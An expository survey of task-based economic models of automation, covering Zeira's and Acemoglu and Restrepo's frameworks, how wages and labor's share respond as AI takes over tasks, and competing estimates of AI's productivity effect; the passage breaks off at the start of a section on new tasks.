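# Task-based automation models and when human labor stops mattering economically

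## How task models describe work, and three meanings of economic irrelevance

Task-based models treat production as many separate tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. Economists use them to study how output, wages and the split of income between workers and the owners of machines change as machines take over more tasks. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit the first such model to the economist David Champernowne, in 1961. Joseph Zeira made the idea part of a theory of economic growth in 1998, and most of the models that economists now apply to advanced AI descend from Zeira's.

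In this literature, a task is a unit of work needed to produce output. A person can do it and, after automation, so can a machine. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019) gives the example of making a shirt, which involves designing it, extracting the fibers, spinning them into yarn, weaving the yarn and dyeing the cloth, as well as accounting, marketing, transport and sales. Automation happens when machines become able to do a task that only people could do before. The share of automated tasks, Φ, is the fraction of all tasks that machines can do. Full automation means Φ = 1, though people may still do some of the work.

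### Why tasks and not jobs

Jobs are a poor unit for analyzing automation, although public discussion usually focuses on which ones will disappear. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did routine record-keeping, the kind of work that computers were about to take over. Since then, the pay of accounting clerks has risen by 39% and their number has fallen by 32%. Over the same period, the pay of inventory clerks has fallen by 13% and their number has grown by 175%.

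The economists Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that "every job is a bundle of tasks," and they trace the different histories of two jobs to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and simple arithmetic, leaving the difficult reconciliations, which fewer people could do. Scanners and inventory systems took over the more difficult work of tracking and pricing, leaving counting and stocking shelves, which nearly anyone could do. The pattern also held across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, where a one-standard-deviation rise in the expertise an occupation's tasks required was associated with an 18% wage increase.

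In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, at higher pay. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that radiologists do more than read scans, so a machine that reads scans well can make the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers because he thinks AI will automate all of their tasks. Nakamura and Zeira had already pointed out that a taxi driver also makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. The driver could still do both in a world of self-driving cars, but would probably lose the job anyway. So counting the tasks left over does not settle what happens to a job, because someone must also find it worthwhile to pay a person to do them.

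Task models also replaced an older approach in economics. Economists used to write output directly as a function of capital and labor, and they modeled all technical progress as making one or the other more productive in all tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo object that this misdescribes a welding robot, which moves welding from people to machines without making welders or existing machines better at what they do. The older approach also left unclear whether a better computer counts as more capital or as a more productive user. In a task model, a better computer raises the productivity of capital in the tasks that computers already do, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) observe in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

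The older approach also fits the data poorly. In its standard versions, progress that favors skilled workers always raises the real wages of unskilled workers too, but the real wages of less-educated Americans have stagnated or fallen over several decades. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares the explanations using data on 500 groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016. Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84% of the differences in wage growth between the groups, while the paper's proxies for the older kind of skill-biased progress account for a few percentage points at most. This strongly supports the task approach, but only for relative wages, because the method cannot detect a gain or loss that all the groups share.

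How finely to divide work is partly a matter of choice, and the choice affects whether new tasks ever appear. The US government's occupational database lists teaching economics as one task of an economist. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide it into much smaller tasks, such as recalling theories, preparing slides and decoding a student's question. At that level, they see no new tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot is a new job, for example, but it consists of old operations such as reading an output and deciding whether to try again. Acemoglu and Restrepo use larger units, so they count programming and database design as new tasks that created demand for labor.

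### The common formula

Nearly all of these models share a skeleton. There are many tasks. Labor can do every one of them, and capital (machines, software, computers) can do the fraction Φ. Within an automated task the two are perfect substitutes, so that enough capital replaces a worker completely. Across the whole economy they are imperfect substitutes, because people and machines specialize in different tasks. A formula then combines the amounts of all the tasks into total output Y:

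Y = A · [ average over all tasks of y^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is the amount of a given task and A is productivity, which multiplies the whole expression. This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

An example with two tasks shows what σ does. Suppose output is delivered meals, cooking and delivery have equal weight, and 100 units of each yield 100 units of output. Let σ be 0.5. If machines raise cooking to 1,000 units while delivery stays at 100, output rises to about 182. A million units of cooking would raise it to just under 200, which is the ceiling no matter how much cooking is added. At a σ of 0.2, the ceiling is about 119. As σ approaches zero, the ceiling approaches 100. In that limit, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, so extra cooking is useless without extra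 delivery.

When σ is 2, output has no ceiling. A thousand units of cooking yield an output of 433, and a million yield about 255,000. If delivery stops altogether, output falls to zero when σ is 0.5, but only to 25 when σ is 2. The dividing line is σ = 1, below which every task is essential and unlimited amounts of one still leave output limited by the other.

Jones and Tonetti use a version of the formula without the averaging. In this version, if the output of every task but one is infinite, total output equals the output of the remaining task. They call tasks that limit output in this way weak links. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so by Jones's reasoning an infinite supply of it would make Americans about 2% richer.

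Most of the models set σ below 1. Nakamura and Zeira set it above 1 so that producers in their model adopt every newly invented task, which they would not do if σ were below 1. Jones and Tonetti accept this logic but prefer to describe innovation as new procedures for old tasks, because when tasks are complements, adding one can lower output by introducing another possible weak link. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

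When machines do all the automated tasks and people do the rest, the formula shrinks to one with two ingredients, the total stock of capital K and the total amount of labor L:

Y = A · [ Φ^(1/σ) · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−Φ)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Automation is a rise in Φ. It spreads the available capital over more tasks and concentrates the available people on fewer.

### Wages and the labor share

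The wage, w, equals the marginal product of labor, which is the output that one more unit of labor adds when everything else stays the same. Competition between employers keeps the two equal, because a firm that offered less would lose its workers to a rival and one that offered more would lose money on the last person it hired. Real employers often have some power over pay, which the simplest models leave out.

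A worker's marginal product depends on scarcity as much as on skill. One more delivery driver is worth a lot to a kitchen with a thousand meals waiting, but nothing to a kitchen with none. Automation can therefore raise or lower wages. Cheap, plentiful machine work makes the remaining human tasks relatively scarce, which pushes wages up, but it also leaves more people competing for those tasks, which pushes wages down.

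The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers, or wL/Y. Autor and Thompson put it at roughly 60% in today's industrialized economies. It falls whenever output per worker grows faster than the wage. If wages grew by 1% a year and output per worker by 5%, then after fifty years the wage would be 64% higher and the labor share would have fallen from 60% to below 9%. After a hundred years the wage would be 2.7 times its starting level and the labor share a little over 1%.

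### Three different events

People who predict that human labor will stop mattering may mean any of three things: wages will fall, the labor share will go to zero, or output will no longer depend on human work, so that production would continue much as before if everyone stopped working. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2021), a survey of the field, treats the first two as separate outcomes. The third needs its own measure, the withdrawal loss, which is the fraction of output lost if a given part or all of the workforce stops working.

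Philip Trammell describes an economy in which the three come apart, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. Capital can produce output with no labor at all, but people and machines still complement each other a little, so more capital means higher wages. The formula Y = (√K + √L)² has these properties. With L fixed at 1, it yields the following:

| Capital (K) | Output (Y) | Wage (w) | Labor share | Loss if all workers stop |
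|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% | 2% |

The wage rises fiftyfold while labor's share and the economy's need for labor both fall almost to zero. A worker in the last row is far richer than one in the first but could do far less damage by going on strike. Trammell adds the case in which machines replace people perfectly. Wages then stay at what a person can produce unaided, however much capital is added.

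The labor share can also be much smaller than the withdrawal loss, so one can't substitute for the other. In the common formula with σ at 0.5, nine tasks in ten automated and ten units of capital for each unit of labor, workers receive 11% of income. Output falls by about 0.1% if one worker in a hundred leaves, but it falls to zero if all of them leave, because nobody does the remaining tenth of the tasks, each of which is essential. Wages reflect what the last worker adds, and the whole workforce can contribute much more than that amount multiplied by the number of workers.

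A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence that wages are about to fall. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* proves that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, one labor share maximizes the wage, and that this level depends only on the amount of capital per worker. While the share is above that level, further automation both raises wages and cuts labor's share. Estimates put the share above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries. This suggests that the next steps of automation will raise wages there. It is much less informative about an economy in which machines can do nearly everything, because further automation lowers wages once the share drops below the wage-maximizing level.

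The gains from trade are also an argument for expecting wages to rise even then. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, Trammell notes that people gain from trading with machines as long as the machines are not better at everything in the same proportion, much as Italians earn more than they would if they were alone in the world. Trammell still thinks wages could fall to zero, for instance because work requires other scarce inputs.

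The three events can happen decades apart and in more than one order. Wages might drop during a burst of automation and recover later, while people continue to do many tasks throughout. The labor share might fall for a long time while production still depends entirely on a few human tasks. Full automation would end that strict dependence, but if there were few machines at that point, a general strike would still reduce output by a large fraction, and the loss would shrink only as the stock of machines grew.

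Economists using similar task models disagree about which of these events to expect. In Zeira's 1998 model, wages keep rising while some tasks stay human, although the labor share goes to zero. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always cuts the labor share and may reduce the demand for labor, but new tasks that people do better than machines raise both, so the outcome depends on new tasks. Korinek and Suh find that near full automation, wages collapse to the return on a machine doing the same work. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo expects wages to survive and to be higher on average than before AI could do all valuable work, while labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that in the later economy "we would not be missed".

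## Zeira's view: machines raise wages as long as some tasks stay human

Joseph Zeira designed the model in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998) to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In the model, new machines let producers make the same good with less labor but more capital. Producers adopt these machines only in countries that are already productive, and adoption then makes the gaps between countries much larger.

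Employers buy a machine only when it costs less than the labor it replaces. Suppose a machine replaces one worker and costs $15,000 a year to own and run. An employer who pays workers $40,000 a year will buy it, but one who pays $4,000 will not. Only the high-wage country therefore uses the machine, even though it is available in both. Output per worker rises there, wages follow, and a more expensive machine then becomes worth buying.

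Parts of this idea predate Zeira. In a 1961 model, Champernowne showed how choices between labor and machines add up to a production formula for the whole economy. Zeira also cites a 1962 book by the historian H. J. Habakkuk on American and British technology. Zeira added a growing economy in which automation changes the wages that producers compare with the cost of machines.

### How wages and machines push each other up

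Zeira (2006), in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, writes out the adoption condition. A producer can make a unit of some good by hand, using l units of labor and k units of capital (tools and buildings), or by machine, using m units of capital and no labor. If w is the wage and R is the cost of using a unit of capital for one period, the machine is at least as cheap when:

(m − k) / l ≤ w / R

The left side is the extra capital needed to save one unit of labor. This amount varies by task, so producers automate the tasks for which it is below the ratio of wages to capital costs and leave the others to people. When the ratio rises, they automate more tasks.

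Automation in turn raises the ratio through the productivity effect, in which cheaper output from automation increases demand for labor in the remaining tasks. Higher wages then make the next machine worth adopting, and the cycle repeats.

Whether the cycle continues depends on how productive the economy is to begin with. As machines spread, the return on capital falls, but in Zeira's model it never falls below a floor. This floor is higher in a more productive economy and lower where machines are expensive. If the floor is above the return that savers require, people keep investing and wages rise without limit. If it is below, investment eventually stops and automation ends partway. In a very unproductive economy, automation never starts. Monopoly power has the same effect as low productivity because it holds down wages, which weakens the incentive to buy machines.

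Two regions that differ only in productivity can therefore end up on different sides of the threshold, one growing forever and the other stagnating. Zeira cites estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison that income per person in Western Europe, its overseas offshoots and Japan was about 30% higher than in the rest of the world in 1500 and about twice as high by 1820, when industrialization was getting under way. These figures are consistent with Zeira's explanation, but also with many others of why industrialization began where it did.

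### The simplest version, with numbers

Economists usually work with a stripped-down form of the model, in which σ equals 1 and a unit of capital does as much in an automated task as a unit of labor does in a human one. The common formula then becomes what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function. Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura (2023), in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, derive it with its constants, which most presentations drop:

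Y = A · (K/Φ)^Φ · (L/(1−Φ))^(1−Φ)

The share of automated tasks, Φ, is now the exponent on capital. When σ is 1, buyers spend the same amount on every task whatever its price, so if machines do a third of the tasks, a third of all income goes to capital. The labor share is 1 − Φ, and the wage is (1 − Φ) · Y/L. Automation lowers the labor share and raises output per worker, so the wage rises if output per worker grows by a larger factor than the labor share shrinks.

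In an economy with A = 1, one unit of labor and 13.5 units of capital, where machines do a third of the tasks, output is 4.5 and the wage is 3. The table shows how the wage changes if machines suddenly become able to do more tasks, first with the same capital and then after investment has restored capital to its initial three times annual output.

| Share of automated tasks (Φ) | Labor share | Wage with the original capital | Wage after capital has caught up |
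|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% | 3.0 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.7 | 6 |
| 75% | 25% | 3.1 | 64 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.4 | about 51,000 |

The last column shows Zeira's result most clearly, with the wage rising enormously while the labor share falls. But in the third column, a jump to 90% automation cuts the wage by half, because 13.5 units of capital are too few to make the remaining human tasks very scarce. The wage could also take a long time to recover. To reach the wage in the bottom right corner, the economy would need more than 100,000 times its original capital, which would take over two centuries at 5% growth a year.

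This temporary fall in wages cannot happen in Zeira's own growth model. Producers adopt each machine only when wages have risen enough to justify it, so automation never outpaces capital accumulation. This reasonably describes the steam engine or the tractor. It fits less well if one invention suddenly makes many tasks cheap to automate, and Korinek and Suh built their scenarios around that possibility.

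### The conflict with the historical record

The simple model wrongly predicts that past automation should have pushed capital's share of income toward 100% and accelerated growth. With A growing at 1% a year, output per worker grows at 1.5% when a third of tasks are automated and at 4% when three quarters are, because higher productivity leads to more capital, which adds more to output when it can do more tasks. Labor's share actually stayed near two thirds for most of the industrial era, and US growth was fairly steady through the twentieth century. The economist Nicholas Kaldor listed both regularities in 1961, and growth theorists still use them to test models.

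In 2006, Zeira fixed the problem by adding a second good, services such as teaching and the arts, which machines cannot help produce. Workers leave industry for services, where their pay keeps rising because industry could always hire them back. Under plausible assumptions about saving, the labor share settles at 60% if people spend two thirds of their budgets on services. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's solution, new human tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones.

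Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, get a stable labor share without new tasks or a protected sector. They only set σ below 1, which makes tasks complements and produces the Baumol effect. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, expand. Growth then depends less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

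The meals from the previous section show how this works. With σ at 0.5, making cooking ten times as plentiful cuts its part of total spending from a half to 9%, because its price falls by far more than its quantity rises. Machines that become abundant lose income in the same way. In the common formula, the ratio of capital's income to labor's is:

(Φ / (1−Φ))^(1/σ) · (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Automation raises the first factor. Capital accumulation lowers the second when σ is below 1, because its exponent is then negative. The labor share falls if automation has the larger effect and rises if capital accumulation does.

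Aghion and colleagues show that labor can keep a stable share of income when automation proceeds at a constant rate. Suppose that each year machines become able to do 1% of the tasks that still need people. After a century people do 37% of all tasks, and after two centuries 13%. The same workforce is spread over fewer tasks, so each task gets more labor. The long-run growth rate of output per worker is the rate of automation divided by 1 − σ, or 2% a year when σ is 0.5. In their simulation with growth of this size, capital's share starts at zero and levels off at about a third. Labor keeps the other two thirds indefinitely, and wages grow as fast as output, even though people eventually do almost none of the tasks.

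The tie holds only if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. In an economy with σ at 0.5 that invests 21% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, labor's share settles at two thirds if the automation rate is 1% and at 38% if the rate is 4%. At 8% or more, it goes to zero. Aghion and colleagues mention this limit in a footnote and credit Restrepo with finding it, but it matters a great deal for AI because the hopeful result depends on the speed of automation as well as on σ.

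They also acknowledge that the steady path unrealistically requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. Machines also get better at tasks they already do, as when the combine harvester replaced the early tractor. Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, allow for both kinds of progress. In their model, capital's share equals Φ divided by an index of how productive machines are at the automated tasks, so automation raises the share, better machines lower it, and the two effects can cancel out.

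This would explain why investment in computers has stayed high even though the number of calculations a computer does per second has risen about a hundred billion times since the Second World War. By Baumol's logic, that increase should have made computing a negligible part of spending, much like farming, but computers have kept taking over new tasks. The model requires the two kinds of progress to stay in balance, however, and AI won't necessarily advance them equally. Aghion and colleagues write that too little is known about automation to say which force will dominate.

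### What the remaining tasks have to be like

All of these results depend on Zeira's assumption that machines become more expensive without limit as automation approaches the last tasks. He gives chief executives and engineers as examples of people who are very hard to replace. This assumption lets wages rise forever. If a machine could do even the hardest task at a finite cost, the adoption condition would cap wages, because above some wage no producer would hire a person for anything. Engineers also look like a less safe example than they did in 2006, now that AI writes much of the code at the leading AI companies.

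Susskind (2017), in *A Model of Technological Unemployment*, objects to the assumption that machines will keep complementing people in the remaining tasks. The model adds a second, more advanced type of capital that takes over those tasks too. In it, workers move into a shrinking set of tasks, and wages fall steadily to zero.

The models also treat workers as interchangeable. When 13% of tasks are left, the whole workforce does them, and a former truck driver does them as well as anyone else. If people cannot move between jobs so easily, high wages in the remaining work may reach only a few of them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) assumes that a job keeps a human worker as long as at least one of its tasks needs a person. Near full automation, the number of such jobs can shrink, reducing total labor income, while average income in the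 surviving jobs holds steady or even rises. Zeira's view would then seem correct to anyone who looked only at the pay of people still working.

### When machines can do everything

A constant rate of automation never brings Φ to 1. Some essential tasks always remain that only people can do, however small their share becomes, so the model is a poor guide to the final move to full automation. When Aghion and colleagues do consider full automation, output becomes A · K, and growth accelerates for as long as A keeps rising. This formula does not include labor, so we cannot use it to calculate what a person who still wanted to work would earn.

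Ikeshita and colleagues fill this gap for the case where σ is 1. In their main model, machines can do every task, and producers choose between people and machines according to price. Output is then the sum of capital and labor, each multiplied by its own productivity. If both productivities are 1, a worker earns 1 regardless of how much capital there is. With 9 units of capital per worker, machines do 90% of the tasks and output per worker is 10. With 99 units, machines do 99% of the tasks and output per worker is 100, but the wage is still 1. More capital makes labor more productive, as in Zeira's model, but it also leads producers to automate more tasks, and the two effects on the wage cancel exactly. If saving is high enough, output grows forever without further invention, while wages stay constant.

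The result weakens slightly when people are better at some tasks than at others. Wages then rise with capital, but only toward a ceiling, which is a person's productivity in the task people do best.

Suppose that machines can never do the last 10% of tasks. With 99 units of capital per worker, output is 87 instead of 100, but the wage is 8.7 instead of 1. If σ is 0.5 rather than 1, output is only 55 and the wage is 30. Workers are much better off in the poorer economy, where production still requires their labor. Growiec, in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds the same reversal for single complex tasks: automating some of the steps raises demand for human work on the others, but automating all of them turns people and machines from complements into substitutes.

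Complementary tasks may not protect workers in the meantime. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines get better at a task by learning from data generated whenever anyone performs it. If tasks are complements, the economy has to keep producing plenty of the ones that machines do badly. People do that work, and the resulting data train the machines that replace them. Wages rise at first and then stagnate. When the model allows capital to accumulate, output growth becomes explosive, but wages still stagnate in the long run. When tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another, automation can stay partial and wages can grow without limit, which is roughly the opposite of what Aghion and colleagues would lead one to expect.

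Even so, machines can replace workers slowly in this model. With a fixed stock of capital, people's share of tasks eventually declines as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before, rather than the same time as under the constant rate that Aghion and colleagues assume. People would keep some tasks for a very long time because using machines for them would cost more, but their wages would have stopped growing.

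## Acemoglu and Restrepo's view: the outcome depends on whether new tasks appear

In the models of Zeira and of Aghion and colleagues, automation can only shrink the part of production that people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, add an opposing force, the invention of new tasks in which people have an advantage. What happens to workers depends largely on whether machines take over old tasks faster than inventors create new ones.

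In 1952 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which engines had made redundant, and doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. In an early draft of *The Race between Machine and Man* (2015), Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have an advantage in new, more complex tasks.

In the model, all tasks lie on a line from the simplest to the most complex. The economy uses only the tasks in a window from N − 1 to N. Machines can do the tasks in the window up to some point I, and people do the rest. Automation moves I up the line. When someone invents a new task, N moves up and the oldest task drops out of the window. Railways had this effect when they replaced stagecoaches and created work for machinists, repairmen and conductors.

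The share of automated tasks is Φ = I − (N − 1), which leaves people with 1 − Φ = N − I. If I and N increase at the same speed, this share and the labor share both stay constant. Machines eventually take over each task, but people move on to new ones. The model has this property because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are more productive relative to machines in tasks with a higher index.

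### Three effects on the wage

When σ is 1, the wage is w = (1 − Φ) · Y/L, as in the simple version of Zeira's model. A small change in the wage therefore has three parts:

growth of w = growth of Y/L − ΔI/(1−Φ) + ΔN/(1−Φ)

Growth of output per worker, Y/L, is the productivity effect. The term with ΔI, the fraction of tasks that machines have just taken over, is the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labor when people lose tasks. The term with ΔN is the reinstatement effect, the rise in demand for labor when new tasks appear that people do better than machines. New tasks also raise output, because producers adopt them only if doing so lowers costs, so they raise wages through both the reinstatement and productivity effects. Automation raises wages through the productivity effect and lowers them through the displacement effect. Other values of σ change the sizes of these effects but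 not their directions.

The displacement effect is the same size however good the machine is, but the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a self-checkout till costs a store almost as much as a cashier, it adds almost nothing to output, but the cashier still has to look for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like this "so-so technologies."

Suppose workers receive 60% of income and machines then take over five more of every 100 tasks, raising Φ from 40% to 45%. The table shows the results when σ is 1, first with the existing capital stock, then after investors have added capital until its return is back to its original level.

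| Cost of the machine compared with the worker | Output at once | Wage at once | Wage after new investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | +0.6% | −8% | +2% |
| 90% lower | +12% | +2% | +23% |

With capital fixed, a further small step of automation raises the wage only if the natural log of the ratio of the worker's cost to the machine's exceeds 1/(1−Φ), where 1−Φ is the workers' share of income. When workers receive 60% of income, the worker must cost more than about 5.3 times as much as the machine. When they receive 30%, the worker must cost more than about 28 times as much. So the more an economy has already automated, the larger the cost advantage the next machine needs to keep wages from falling.

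The last column shows the effect once investment has brought the return on capital back to its old level. The whole productivity gain then goes to labor, because it is the only input that nobody can accumulate, and even a so-so technology raises the wage a little. But this adjustment takes time, and if new waves of automation keep arriving, the economy may never complete it.

### How cheap labor steers invention

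So far, the rates of automation and task creation have come from outside the model. In the fuller version, inventors choose between automating tasks and creating new ones based on profit, which tends to keep the two rates in balance.

If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheaper relative to capital. The next machine then saves its buyer less money, so it is less profitable to invent, while new tasks that use labor become cheaper to carry out and more profitable to invent. Researchers switch from automation to new tasks, N catches up with I, and the labor share recovers. Zeira's cycle depends on the same relative price, but in the opposite direction, because expensive labor encourages automation.

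In their 2015 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that a long period of rapid automation might be followed by one that favors labor, and in the abstract they write simply that the equilibrium "self corrects." In the 2018 abstract, they include an exception in which machines end up doing every task if the long-run cost of capital is low enough relative to the wage.

A new task is worth introducing only if a person can do it for less than a machine can do the task it replaces. Suppose a person in the newest task produces twice as much per hour as a machine does in the oldest. At a wage of $30 an hour, matching an hour of the machine's output costs $15 in labor. If the machine costs $20 an hour, the new task is worth introducing. If the machine costs $10, it isn't, so nobody has a reason to invent more tasks like it and all research goes into automation. People could still find work by accepting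 less than the machine costs, as in the model of Ikeshita and colleagues, but production would no longer require their labor.

A milder failure occurs when automation becomes permanently easier to invent, for example because of a breakthrough in computing. The economy then settles into a new balance where machines do a larger share of the tasks, and labor never regains its old share of income. Advanced AI could plausibly cause either failure, since it makes automation easier to invent and might make machine work very cheap. In a short brief on the 2018 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo write that there is "no guarantee" that the correcting force is powerful enough.

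Even when the correction works, the market automates too much. Many workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, a surplus that economists call a rent. If a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $22 in another job, and a machine does the same work for $25, the employer saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, but the economy loses $3 because it uses $25 of machinery to free labor worth $22. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that a planner who valued labor at what workers could earn elsewhere would automate less and create more new tasks.

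### Acemoglu's position in 2026

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) applies these ideas to current policy. Restrepo, meanwhile, has turned to modeling economies in which AI can do all valuable work.

Acemoglu and Restrepo associate automation with the fall in labor's share of value added in US manufacturing, from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. They ask why the US labor share rose for most of the twentieth century, even though automation began in the eighteenth. They argue that new tasks did by far the most to offset automation, and they cite an estimate that more than six in ten workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also point out that labor shares are higher in rich countries, which have automated more, than in poor ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, because rich and poor countries differ in many other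 ways.

New tasks can restore labor's share of income without helping the workers whom machines displaced. British weavers' earnings fell by two thirds in the early nineteenth century, and other people took the better-paid jobs that railways and offices later created. In the United States, automation after 1980 mostly replaced production and clerical work, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often required a degree.

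Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by their effect on expertise, using electricians as their main example. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, and a lighter, quicker model makes the work faster still, but wages can fall if the price of the work drops by more than output rises. A robot that installs cable makes the electrician's skill obsolete. Other tools let less expert workers do an expert's job, which helps the newcomers and hurts the experts. The pulse oximeter did this by replacing a blood draw and a laboratory analysis. Ethernet and fiber optics created new kinds of wiring work. Acemoglu and colleagues call only technologies that create new work "unambiguously pro-worker."

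They think AI could create many such tasks, but their examples are weak evidence for this. The electrical company Schneider Electric has built an assistant that reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports. The authors expect it to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no data on wages and acknowledge that it could also increase competition. The one tool they call unequivocally pro-worker, a training aid for aircraft mechanics moving into spaceflight, is hypothetical. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asks where generative AI's new tasks will come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet."

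Acemoglu and colleagues also believe that the market will not supply enough of these tools on its own. Employers gain from making well-paid workers replaceable, AI companies have built their businesses around selling automation, and the field's highest goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as machines that exceed all human capabilities. The US tax code also favors software over staff. They propose changing the tax code and having the government, which plays a large role in health care and education, buy AI that supports nurses and teachers.

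One objection is that an AI able to advise an expert could soon replace the expert. They reply that automation requires near-perfect reliability, while a collaborator can be useful despite making mistakes, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. This argument is good when the stakes are high and errors are hard to notice. It is weaker when people can easily check results, and it weakens in all kinds of work as AI becomes more reliable. The authors themselves think AI will probably automate many core roles in coding, customer service, translation and driving.

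They call AGI "distant" but say they cannot definitively reject the opposite view. Acemoglu still held a similar position in October 2026. In posts that the economist Joshua Gans collected as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), Acemoglu agrees that current models have impressive capabilities but suggests that the companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence.

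### How large is the productivity effect of AI?

Whether AI resembles the upper or the lower row of the wage table depends on how much it lowers costs. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, puts it close to the upper row. The forecast relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which implies that a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving times that part's share of the economy. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of US tasks within a decade and improve productivity in them by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year.

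In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula and got a central estimate ten times as high. The table compares their inputs with those they attribute to Acemoglu.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, central case | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those in which using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
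| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labor's share of costs in these tasks | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Different estimates of the share of exposed tasks account for the largest part of the gap. Acemoglu used a study of whether language models could greatly shorten the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require. They also assume that the share of tasks roughly equals the share of GDP, which may not be true.

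Their argument about cost is the stronger one. The 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they recently had, using AI would be cost-effective in about half of the exposed tasks by the end of the decade.

Aghion and Bunel also used past technologies to estimate AI's effect on productivity growth. Electricity raised annual productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 percentage points in the 1920s, and digital technology raised it in the United States by 0.8 points around 2000, so they expect AI to add something in that range. Neither of their methods counts AI's contribution to research. In its 2024 post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economics blog Marginal Revolution criticized Acemoglu's forecast for the same omission. It argued that if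 large gains from better science arrive in years ten to fifteen, a forecast that stops at year ten is misleading even if it is literally correct.

Later estimates using related methods are mostly closer to Aghion and Bunel's. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2025), OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of how people use its AI model, Claude.

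Acemoglu's forecast relies on dated estimates of cost savings. They came from two studies published in 2023, one of ChatGPT and one of an AI assistant for customer service staff, and AI has since become far more capable. But official statistics have not yet shown the forecast to be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity still appears small and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in US productivity growth to causes older than generative AI. These findings are consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also with a delay like that of electricity, whose gains took about thirty years to arrive because factories had to reorganize around it.

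Economists' growth expectations have since risen. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) argue against forecasts of explosive growth, but they still consider 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next ten to fifteen years, compared with average US growth of about 3% since 1947. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030 and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15% a year. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so the productivity and displacement effects are both very large.

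### If new tasks are old ones recombined

None of these estimates tests the assumption that people will be better than machines at new tasks. In the past there was good reason to believe it. A loom could only weave, so each new task stayed with people until someone built a machine for it. An AI system that can do many kinds of work doesn't need a separate invention for each one.

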